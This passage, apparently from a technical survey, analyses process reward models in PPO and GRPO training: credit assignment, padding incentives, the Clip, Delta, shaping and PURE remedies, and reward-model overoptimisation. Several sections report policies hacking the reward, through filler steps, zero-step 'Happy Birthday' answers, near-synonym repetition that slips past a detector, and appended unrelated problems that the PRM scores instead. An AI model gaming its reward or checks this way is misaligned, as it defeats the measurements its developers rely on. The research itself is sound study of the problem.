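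$$\delta_h = r_h + V(s_{h+1}) - V(s_h), \qquad \hat A_h = \delta_h + \lambda\,\delta_{h+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{h+2} + \dots,$$

where $V$ is the value network's prediction of the reward still to come, and is zero once the solution ends. The quantity $\delta_h$ measures how much better things look after step $h$ than before it. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is the actual return minus the predicted one. With $\lambda = 0$, only the step's own $\delta$ counts.

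Suppose two rollouts answer the same question. Rollout A has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and ends in a wrong answer, while rollout B scores 0.9 on all three steps and ends in the right one. This example ignores the answer reward and the KL penalty, and assumes the value network predicts the two rollouts' average remaining reward at each position, which is 2.35 before the first step, 1.45 before the second and 0.60 before the third. With $\lambda = 1$, A's steps get advantages of −0.35, −0.35 and −0.30, so the two sound steps are penalized slightly more than the bad one. With $\lambda = 0$, the advantages are 0, −0.05 and −0.30, so nearly all the penalty falls on the last step. B's advantages are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

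A low $\lambda$ therefore assigns credit more precisely, but only if the value network is accurate partway through a solution. Training such a network is hard when the only reward arrives on the last token, as *DeepSeekMath* notes when it argues for dropping the value network.

### Step scores in GRPO

The *DeepSeekMath* version of GRPO pools every step score from every rollout of the question, normalises the scores, and then sums them from each step to the end of its rollout:

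$$\tilde r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)}, \qquad \hat A_{i,j} = \sum_{k\ge j}\tilde r_{i,k}.$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the score of step $j$ in rollout $i$, and $R$ is the pool. For rollouts A and B, the pool has six scores, with a mean of 0.783 and a population standard deviation of 0.219.

| | A, step 1 | A, step 2 | A, step 3 | B, step 1 | B, step 2 | B, step 3 |
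|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Normalised score | 0.53 | 0.08 | −2.20 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Advantage | −1.60 | −2.13 | −2.20 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.53 |

The update makes A's first step less likely, even though it scored 0.9, well above the mean. The sum adds the third step's −2.20 to the advantage of every earlier step, which brings the first step's advantage down to −1.60.

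Later scores are carried back to earlier steps because a step can look fine by itself and lead nowhere, so what follows it is evidence about its quality. It takes many rollouts to tell whether the first step caused the later failure. If A and B opened with the same words and had the same length, the −1.60 and the +1.60 would cancel, and the update would not push that line's probability up or down. This cancellation can't happen for a line that appears in only one rollout.

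B's advantages are harder to justify. Its three steps have identical scores, yet the first gets three times as much credit as the last, only because more steps follow it. The advantages also depend on where the program splits the text into steps. If B's last two lines formed a single step that scored 0.9, the advantage of its first step would fall from 1.60 to 1.20, with almost no change to the text. The policy writes its own line breaks, so training can change how many scores a rollout receives. Wang, Tian and colleagues call the consequences of this forward sum a "cumulative trap".

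Whether the sum makes sense depends on what the scores measure. Adding up unnormalised progress scores from a step onward gives that step's ordinary advantage. This is not true of correctness scores. If a step counts as correct only when every earlier step is correct too, one early mistake lowers all the later scores, and summing them penalises the policy for that mistake again at each later step.

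### Other ways to assign the credit

*VeriGate* instead sums the raw scores first and then normalises the sums. In the example, this fixes the result for A's first step, which gets +0.68, but B's last step gets −0.72 even though it scored high and B's answer is right. This happens because the sum for the last step of any rollout contains only one score, and the pooled mean doesn't adjust for that. *VeriGate* uses this formula only when every rollout for a question is wrong, so it would use ordinary answer-based GRPO for this pair.

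*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that operate software through its graphical interface, uses the step scores without summing them. It normalises them across the group, multiplies each by a coefficient, and adds the result to the advantage from the final outcome. B's three steps then get equal credit. In A, the outcome contributes −1 to every step, so with a coefficient of 1 the first step's advantage is still −0.47. It turns positive only if the coefficient is above about 1.9.

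The table compares the advantages these rules produce from the same six scores. The PPO rows use the predictions assumed above, and the last row leaves out the outcome term.

| Rule | A, step 1 | A, step 2 | A, step 3 | B, step 1 | B, step 2 | B, step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final answer only | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
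| PPO, λ = 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| GRPO, normalise then sum | −1.60 | −2.13 | −2.20 | 1.60 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| GRPO, sum then normalise | 0.68 | −0.46 | −1.48 | 1.56 | 0.42 | −0.72 |
| GRPO, normalise without summing | 0.53 | 0.08 | −2.20 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

PPO shows little position effect because its baseline shrinks as the solution nears its end. SPRO, the method in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization*, gives GRPO something similar by comparing a step only with steps at the same position in other rollouts. It adds up rewards from the start of the solution up to that step, instead of from that step to the end. With the scores in the example, the two first steps would tie at 0.9 and get zero advantage, and A would fall behind at the second and third steps.

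SPRO reached 17.5% higher test accuracy than answer-only GRPO on mathematics and code. But it also replaces the PRM with rewards computed from the policy's own probabilities, so the gain can't be attributed to comparing steps by position. Comparing by position can also mismatch steps, since the second step of one solution may serve the same purpose as the fourth step of another.

A *VeriGate* experiment tests the forward sum more directly. Removing only that sum lowered the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy from 72.1% to 70.9% on GSM8K and from 41.6% to 38.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. Information from later steps apparently helped more than the position effect hurt, though the differences are small and come from a single model.

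### The first training results

*MATH-SHEPHERD* (December 2023) contains one of the earliest comparisons. It compares three ways of training two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaMA2 and Mistral, both already fine-tuned on worked solutions. The first was rejection sampling, in which the model wrote eight solutions per question and was fine-tuned on the correct ones. The second was PPO with a learned outcome reward model that scored the whole solution. The third was PPO with a PRM that gave a score at the end of each step. Both reward models were versions of Mistral-7B, and the PRM was trained on hard Monte Carlo labels. The table gives accuracy on the full test sets when the model always writes its most probable next token.

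| Training | LLaMA2, GSM8K | LLaMA2, MATH | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond fine-tuning | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO, step scores | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step scores came first in all four columns. They beat the outcome reward model by a little over 2 points on GSM8K and by 0.8 to 1.7 points on MATH. With test sets of 1,319 and 5,000 problems respectively, each lead is only one to two standard errors, so the consistent direction is more persuasive than any single result.

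The baseline outcome reward in this experiment came from a model that predicted whether a solution was right, even though the team had the correct answers and had used them to produce the step labels. The experiment therefore shows that a learned step reward beat a learned outcome reward, but not how either compares with checking the answer directly.

*DeepSeekMath* (February 2024) made the same comparison under GRPO, training a 1.3-billion-parameter policy with process supervision and with outcome supervision. It used the *MATH-SHEPHERD* method to build the training data for its reward models. Process supervision did better on both benchmarks, but the paper shows this only as curves. The outcome score again came from a trained reward model.

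In the main run, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. On CMATH, a Chinese benchmark with no questions in the reinforcement-learning data, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 88.8%. These figures measure the benefit of reinforcement learning as a whole, because the comparison between process and outcome supervision covered only a smaller model.

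Training improved the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under majority voting over many samples but not its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. The developers concluded that training had made correct answers more frequent in the model's samples without extending the range of problems it could solve. Setlur and colleagues later reported an increase in a measure equivalent to pass@k with progress rewards.

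### One score for the whole rollout

A simpler approach combines the step scores into a single number and then runs ordinary GRPO. Liu and colleagues describe a version that averages the step scores, mixes the average with a reward for the correct answer, and assigns the result to the rollout's last token. Other versions use the minimum or the product instead of the average.

For rollouts A and B, the averages are 0.67 and 0.90, and the minimums are 0.3 and 0.9. With only two rollouts, the choice between average and minimum makes no difference, because GRPO's normalisation turns any gap into advantages of −1 and +1. The choice matters if there is a third rollout, C, that scores 0.6 on all three steps. Using the average, A ranks above C, with advantages of −0.43 and −0.95. Using the minimum, A ranks last, with an advantage of −1.22, and C's advantage is 0. One serious error is therefore penalised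 more than mild doubts throughout when using the minimum, but less when using the average.

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2026, propose a weighted average. They start from a cost argument, that step-level supervision can require more than 20 times as many rollouts as supervision of the final answer. Their formula borrows the attention mechanism of language models. It adds a bonus for early position to each step score $p_i$, and then weights the steps by the products of these adjusted scores:

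$$Q_i = p_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{i+1}}, \qquad r = \frac{1}{n\ln(n+e)}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{e^{Q_iQ_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{Q_iQ_k/T}}\;p_j.$$

The steps run from $i = 0$ to $n-1$. The temperature $T$, which controls how sharply the weights favour the top steps, was 0.3. The factor $\ln(n+e)$ reduces the reward of solutions with many steps.

The formula gives almost equal values for the two example rollouts, 0.503 and 0.516. The weights favour steps that come early and score highly, so a late error has little effect. A's first step gets about 84% of the weight, and its bad third step gets about 1.4%. In the actual training, the final answer still counted against such a rollout, because the rewards for format, answer and step scores had weights of 1, 4 and 3.

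Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 11,000 problems, with four rollouts per question. Its accuracy rose from 28.7% to 36.7% on the 2024 AIME and from 84.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500, while its average AIME response shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. The run took 24 hours on four consumer graphics cards and cost an estimated $38. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the AIME gain amounts to two or three problems.

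They also compared ways of combining the step scores, starting from a different 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with attention weighting than with the average, minimum or maximum, and it hardly improved with the maximum. Responses became longer under the three simple rules and shorter under attention weighting. The length factor in the formula, rather than the attention weights, may account for part of that difference in length.

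Collapsing the step scores gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whatever the formula, just as an outcome reward does. *VeriGate* measures the effect by training the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy against the same PRM in two ways, once on the product of the step scores and once on forward sums for each step, with the answer reward removed. The policy reached 31.2% on GSM8K and 14.2% on MATH-500 with the product, and 67.7% and 34.0% with the sums. Answer-only GRPO did better than both, at 71.1% and 39.8%.

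Lost credit assignment probably doesn't fully explain that gap, since the policy also learned to exploit the collapsed reward. The gap also nearly disappeared when training used only the 2,969 MATH problems that an earlier GRPO run had failed to solve. In that setting, the product gave 64.5% on GSM8K and 36.4% on MATH-500, compared with 68.0% and 35.0% for the full method.

Training with a single reward per rollout still assigns some credit to individual steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with outcome rewards is equivalent to training with a PRM based on Monte Carlo estimates. The effect comes from rollouts that begin with the same text. Suppose half of a group of eight rollouts are correct, so their advantages are +1 and −1, and four of them, three correct and one wrong, share an opening line. The updates to that line average +0.5,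 so the line is in effect scored by how often its continuations succeed, as in Monte Carlo labelling.

This hidden credit can penalize the start of a successful solution. In an example from the same paper, a rollout with a high reward has a negative advantage on its first three tokens and a positive one only on its last, so the update makes those first tokens less likely. The mechanism also stops working once the rollouts diverge, because each line then belongs to a single rollout, and only a separate score for each step can distinguish a good line from a bad one.

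## Rewards that grow with the number of steps

A PRM usually gives each step a score between 0 and 1, so a training algorithm that adds the scores rewards every extra step, however little it contributes. In the example with two rollouts, A has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and a wrong answer, while B scores 0.9 on all three steps and has the right answer. Their sums are 2.0 and 2.7. If A also contains five filler lines, such as "Let us continue carefully", and the PRM gives each of them 0.9, A's sum rises to 6.5.

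Adding a reward for the right answer only changes how much filler A needs to outscore B. If a right answer is worth 5, B earns 7.7, and A overtakes it with seven filler lines, for a total of 8.3.

Normalising the scores within a group doesn't remove the incentive either. With the five filler lines included, the mean of all the scores in A and B is 0.84, so a filler line at 0.9 is still above average. When GRPO normalises the scores and then sums them, the first filler line gets an advantage of 1.85 and the last gets 0.37. The update makes all five more likely, even though A's answer is wrong.

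Exact progress scores don't have this fault, but most PRMs predict correctness or value, and an idle line can score highly on both.

### Solutions made of filler

Gao and colleagues, whose PPO objective appears in the previous section, saw this in 2024. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, and tested it on MATH. They initialized their PRM from the same model and trained it on hard Monte Carlo labels, with eight completions per step. The reward was 5 for a correct answer and up to 1 for each step.

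Before training, the model solved 24.90% of the test problems when it always chose the most probable next token. Training on the outcome reward alone raised this to 30.58%. With the raw step scores added, accuracy was 11.16% after one pass through the training questions, less than half the accuracy before training. The solutions had become much longer, with many more steps. The runs used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1, a hundred times the value in *DeepSeek-R1*, but it didn't prevent the decline.

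One of the trained model's solutions, to a question about the tenth term of a sequence, opens with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". These lines name the parts of a solution without carrying them out, yet the PRM scored the first five steps between 0.93 and 0.98. By the end, the steps are an emoji or single words such as "ready" and "nothing", with low scores of 0.12 to 0.20. Because the return is the sum of the step scores, even these steps increased it, so the policy gained nothing by stopping, and the return reached 146.42.

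Agents that use tools can pad their trajectories with extra actions. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* describes a video-editing agent that, late in training, kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. The process reward encouraged inspection and reflection, and the agent used its limited turns on them.

Gao and colleagues tried several existing remedies. Normalising the step scores delayed the decline, but accuracy still fell from 29.66% after the second epoch to 12.36% after the fifth. They tested two other remedies on finished solutions padded with nonsense steps, a repeated middle step, or a repeated last sentence. This padding shouldn't raise a sound reward.

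*Length normalisation* divides a solution's summed score by its number of steps to give an average. It still favoured a solution that repeated its last sentence enough times. Filler raises the average whenever it scores above it, and five filler lines would raise solution A's average from 0.67 to 0.81. A *length penalty* subtracts a fixed amount for each step, and it failed on all three kinds of padding. The penalty must be at least as large as the filler's score to remove the gain, but a penalty of 0.9 per step would also discourage sound steps.

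### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues then proposed two rules that limit the return. *Clip* makes every step reward zero or negative. It subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from the step score $r_k$ and discards anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.8$, A's rewards are 0, 0 and −0.5. Adding five filler lines that score 0.9 leaves the total at −0.5, and filler that scores below 0.8 lowers it. B's total is 0, the highest possible. However, the rule gives the same reward to a step that scores 0.81 and one that scores 0.99. An extra step can also lower the total but never raise it, so the incentive to write out the working has to come from the answer reward.

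*Delta* pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. In a solution with $K$ steps,

$$r_k^{\text{delta}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1\\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1\\ 0 & \text{if } k = K.\end{cases}$$

The last step gets no process reward because the answer check already judges it. When the algorithm adds up the rewards from step $k$ onward, everything except the first term cancels:

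$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + r_{K-1} = r_k.$$

Apart from the answer reward, a step's return is therefore its own score, however many steps follow. The table applies both rules to A, with $\eta = 0.8$, and leaves out the answer reward. In the padded version, the five filler lines come after the third step.

| Rule | Returns of A's three steps | Returns when five filler lines follow |
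|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.0, 1.1, 0.3 | 6.5, 5.6, 4.8, then 4.5 falling to 0.9 |
| Clip | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, then 0 |
| Delta | 0.9, 0.8, 0 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, then 0.9 four times and 0 |
| Clip, then Delta | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, −0.5, then 0 |

With both rules, A gets no process reward, because its only bad step is its last and Delta doesn't use the last step's score. The whole penalty comes from the wrong answer. In the padded version, the bad step is no longer last, and it is the only step with a negative return.

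On MATH, Clip alone reached 30.30%, Delta alone 30.68%, and the two combined 31.44%. Together they beat the outcome reward alone by 0.86 points. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on five other models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Adding the clipped and differenced scores raised accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points in four and lowered it by 0.4 in the fifth. When the models sampled their answers at random instead of always choosing the most probable token, accuracy rose in all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The step scores probably helped a little, but the two rules had a much larger effect by preventing those scores from doing harm.

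### Potential-based shaping

Researchers found this problem long before they trained language models this way. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

Klassen's lecture slides explain a paper of the same title by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their method gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, and pays the change in potential whenever the agent moves from $s$ to a new state $s'$:

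$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which equals 1 if later rewards count in full. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task.

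The proof shows that the extra reward changes the value of an action from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This subtracts the same amount from every action available in a state, so the best action stays the same. The cyclist now loses as much reward by riding away from the goal as it gains by riding towards it, so riding in a full circle adds no reward overall.

Tasks that end need one more condition. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that over a whole episode the extra rewards add up, for $\gamma = 1$, to

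$$\Phi(s_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(s_{\text{start}}).$$

The designer has to set the final potential to zero because, unlike the starting potential, it depends on the agent's actions. Otherwise, an ending with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 would score higher than one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10.

A PRM can supply the potentials. The potential after step $k$ is the step score $r_k$, except that the bare question and the finished solution both have potential zero. A's rewards are then 0.9, −0.1 and −0.8. The rewards from step $k$ onward add up to $-r_{k-1}$, so the returns are 0, −0.9 and −0.8.

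The terms in Delta's sum also cancel, but Delta subtracts the next step's score from a step's own score, whereas shaping subtracts the previous step's. The return under shaping therefore contains the score of the text before the step, which is the same whatever the policy writes next, so a good baseline removes it. Under Delta, the return contains the step's own score, which changes which step is best. With the weights Gao and colleagues used, a step score that is 0.5 higher outweighs a loss of up to 10 percentage points in the chance of a right answer.

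Delta works only because PPO credits each step with just the rewards from that step onward. Delta's rewards, summed from the first step, equal $r_1$, so an algorithm that maximised this total exactly would ignore every later score. Under PPO, the subtraction of $r_k$ doesn't count against step $k$, because it is part of the reward for step $k-1$.

Shaping therefore offers a guarantee but influences the policy less. It can speed up learning while the value network is inaccurate, but it would add nothing if the baseline were perfect. Delta can teach the policy things the answer reward doesn't, including the PRM's mistakes. If a safe remark scores 0.9 and an attempt at the hard part scores 0.6, Delta favours the remark whenever the policy can choose between them, unless the answer reward outweighs the difference.

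Several recent methods reward each step with the score after it minus the score before it. In *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a step that raises a verifier's confidence from 0.4 to 0.9 earns 0.5, and the rewards for the whole solution add up to the final step's score. Because the intermediate scores cancel in such a sum, *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) saves computation by scoring only the finished response. Padding earns nothing under either method unless it raises the final score. But both methods keep the finished solution's score instead of setting it to zero, so by Grześ's formula the extra reward can still change which solution is best.

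*From Correctness to Utility* (2026) reports that training was steadier with forward differences than with rewards from an ordinary PRM. It also reports reward hacking in runs that used process rewards alone.

In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) do not use a learned PRM. They stop the policy at several points in its solution, make it answer at once, and use the share of right answers as the potential. They also lower $\gamma$ from 1 towards 0.9 as a segment gets longer. A long segment that leaves the potential at 0.8 then earns $0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.08$, so filler is penalized. The exact guarantee of the 1999 theorem no longer holds, but the team proves that correct solutions still earn more in total than incorrect ones.

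On three small models, the method's average accuracy over five benchmarks was 2.6 to 3.8 points higher than that of answer-only GRPO, and it used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. It also redistributes credit among the tokens within each segment, so shaping may not explain the whole gain.

### The minimum instead of the sum

PURE, the method in *Stop Summation*, replaces the sum of future step scores with the lowest of them. People often use PRMs to rank solutions by their lowest-scoring step, and PURE applies the same standard in training.

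One training rollout has three lines of planning followed by six lines of solution, with the first mistake in the fifth line. The PRM in this experiment gives bad steps negative scores. When the algorithm sums the scores, the planning lines get returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the fifth line gets −1.07. The update makes planning more likely and the attempted solution less likely, so over many updates the policy learns to plan and never solve. Pan and colleagues describe the same bias, in which a few high-scoring steps can compensate for a wrong one.

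PURE defines the return from step $t$ as

$$G_t = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t \le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t > w,\end{cases}$$

where $n$ is the number of steps and $w$ is the position of the worst one. Steps after the worst one get nothing, because they cannot change the minimum. Earlier steps share the blame in full, on the argument that they led the policy to write the worst step. This is a weakness as well, since two sound steps before a bad one get the same return as the bad one.

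To avoid rewriting the training code, the developers transform the scores and leave the summation in place:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i.$$

The fraction is a softmax, which gives positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the lowest scores. As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the worst step keeps its whole score and every other step gets zero, so the ordinary sum from step $t$ onward equals $G_t$. The experiments used $T = 0.1$. In a test on one model, average accuracy was 45.6% at that temperature and 42.8% at both 0.01 and 1.

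At $T = 0.1$, A's total is 0.305, close to its lowest score of 0.3. Five filler lines at 0.9 raise it to 0.312, and a hundred would raise it to 0.42. Padding therefore still raises the total slightly in the softmax version, but the total is a weighted average of the step scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

The developers trained their PRM on PRM800K and the policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, with eight rollouts per question. In the runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, training with the summed form collapsed by step 25, even when the algorithm also rewarded correct answers. By step 80, the model trained this way averaged about 30% on five competition-level benchmarks, compared with 39.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model before this training.

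The minimum form remained stable for the first 200 steps. When step scores were the only reward, the policy then began to exploit the PRM at about step 270, raising the process reward while the share of correct answers fell sharply. This happened in every experiment without an answer reward.

The next table gives average accuracy over the five benchmarks. In the last column, the algorithm used step scores on every problem and answer checks on a tenth of them.

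| Starting model | Before training | Step scores only | Outcome reward only | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

Step scores alone did about as well as the outcome reward, and runs with step scores reached the same MATH-500 accuracy in about 30% of the training steps. Using both together performed best for all three models.

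The combination's 53.3% average is less impressive than it looks because most of its lead comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. The combination scored 82.5% on AMC23 and each of the other two methods scored 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. Over the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for step scores only and 45.3% for the outcome reward only. The lead on Qwen2.5-7B is smaller but depends less on AMC23.

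*Stop Summation* also reports results from the best checkpoint of each run. The developers saved a checkpoint every 50 training steps, and picking the best of about ten raises the expected score when the test sets are small. Picking the best checkpoint matters most for the runs trained on step scores alone, because these later collapsed. Anyone who trains this way needs some checked answers to know when to stop, even if the reward doesn't use them.

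### Three kinds of hacking in PURE

The developers group the reward hacking they saw into three kinds. Summing the step rewards encourages one of these, *thinking without solving*. For example, when asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, a policy wrote seven steps with headings about which identities to apply but never substituted a number.

Another is the *one-step solution*, which came from a poor choice of baseline. An early version of PURE subtracted the average step reward of the other rollouts once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 and a one-step solution loses only 0.1. Blank lines marked the boundaries between steps, so the policy learned to leave them out and write the whole solution as one block. In the published example, the block gives the length of a triangle's median as $\sqrt{545}$ instead of 30. The final version uses a baseline that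 doesn't depend on the number of steps.

The last kind is the *zero-step solution*, in which the policy answers a mathematics question with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. A polite opening contains no error, so it scores well, and the PRM's input is only the text so far, so its score cannot reflect that the solution ends there. The minimum form doesn't prevent this, since a solution with one harmless line has a high minimum. This was the most common outcome of training on step scores alone, and later studies also report policies that collapse to an empty sentence.

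Checking answers reduced this problem, but training could still collapse. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B that doubled the weight of the process rewards, long, highly repetitive solutions with correct answers first appeared at training step 361. The answer check gave them full credit, and training collapsed by step 365. The developers tried marking such solutions wrong when a program detected the repetition, but the policy learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the program missed.

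### What a bounded return leaves open

Capping the return stops a policy from earning unlimited reward by adding steps, but some capped rewards can still encourage extra steps. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) used a PRM that writes a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. One of the rewards it tested was 0.4 times the share of steps judged correct, plus 0.6 times the final verdict. This reward can never exceed 1, yet the policy learned to split simple operations into many steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later.

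If one step in that solution is wrong, the longer version raises the share of correct steps from 18/19 to 38/39, which adds 0.011 to the reward. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a small difference can produce a large advantage when the rollouts otherwise have similar rewards.

Another of their rewards had the opposite effect, and the policy learned to put its whole solution into a single step. Each correct step in a solution with $K$ steps earned $1/K$, and the algorithm compared this with the mean over all the steps in the group. A correct step therefore earned 1 in a one-step solution but only 0.1 in a ten-step solution. Step splitting is also a concern for VPPO, which combines step scores with checked answers.

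*Cliff* (2026), which gives credit up to the first mistake, derives a condition under which a wrong rollout cannot gain by extending the valid part of its solution. The main experiments meet this condition by giving that part no share of the credit a correct solution earns. But the paper also argues that the condition isn't necessary, because training should reward extra text if it is real reasoning that takes the solution further before it fails. Only the judge's verdict on the text can distinguish such reasoning from padding, so a formula that looks only at length cannot.

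Limiting the return does not help if the PRM gives its highest score to bad text. The simplest reward in *ScalePRM* was the PRM's final verdict on the whole solution, 0 or 1, so the return could not grow with the number of steps. Without strict format checks, policies learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem they could already solve. The PRM scored the appended problem instead, and the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps while accuracy fell to near zero.

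*PAPO* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a policy trained against a PRM gave three responses to a hard number theory problem. Each response began with 1,500 to 2,000 tokens of real work, then switched to the same exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave that exercise's answer, 2.

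## Reward models that approve empty or fluent but wrong text

Limits on the total reward leave the PRM's own errors in place, and both training and selection favour outputs that benefit from them.

### Selecting for errors

Write the PRM's score as $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the solution's true quality and $Z$ is the PRM's error. A method that looks for high scores finds solutions with a high $X$, but it also finds solutions with a high $Z$. Gao and colleagues (the 2022 study of preference models, not the paper that proposed Clip and Delta) work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and normally distributed. With both averages set to zero,

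$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = x] = x\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the errors vary as much as the quality does, a solution that scores 2 points above average is really only 1 point better than average.

With this kind of random error, selecting harder still helps, because true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly. The error therefore can't explain why true performance eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length and continue to do so after extra words have stopped helping.

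Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that a reward model gives the same score to many different outputs, so a valid proof and an invented one can score equally. If the invented one is easier for the policy to write, the score does not push the policy toward the valid one.

### Curves for true reward

The earlier formula for reinforcement learning, $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, has a counterpart for best-of-N selection:

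$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here too, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ is the gain in the gold model's score. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then found that it still fit with up to 60,000 samples per prompt. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies trained on its labels had between 3 million and 3 billion. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

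Later work extended these curves, still for preference models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data. In their model it is at most roughly

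$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed, $M$ is the number of labelled comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, and $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Data therefore buys safety slowly. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 41%. The predicted form fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, though they tested selection and reweighting of responses, not reinforcement learning.

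Nobody seems to have published curves like these for PRMs. The experiment should be easier on mathematics problems, since an answer check could replace the gold model. The PRM studies below track their runs by training step, so they don't give a formula for how far a policy can safely move.

### Pressure from selection and search

The KL divergence for best-of-N has an exact formula. Give each solution a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, the share of the policy's solutions that the PRM scores lower. One random solution is equally likely to have any rank, while the best of $N$ has the density $Nu^{N-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

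$$\log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

| Samples $N$ | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.20 | 1.10 | The comparison of label sources by Zhang and colleagues |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | *MATH-SHEPHERD* |
| 1,860 | 6.53 | 2.56 | *Let's Verify Step by Step* |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | The preference-model test |

The density also shows that best-of-N can make a solution at most $N$ times as likely. If the policy writes an exploit once in a million solutions, best-of-256 returns it at most once in about 3,900 runs. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because repeated updates can raise the exploit's probability to nearly 1.

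KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-N. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting policy for the same amount of improvement or over-optimisation. When they compared the methods by proxy score instead, the two looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

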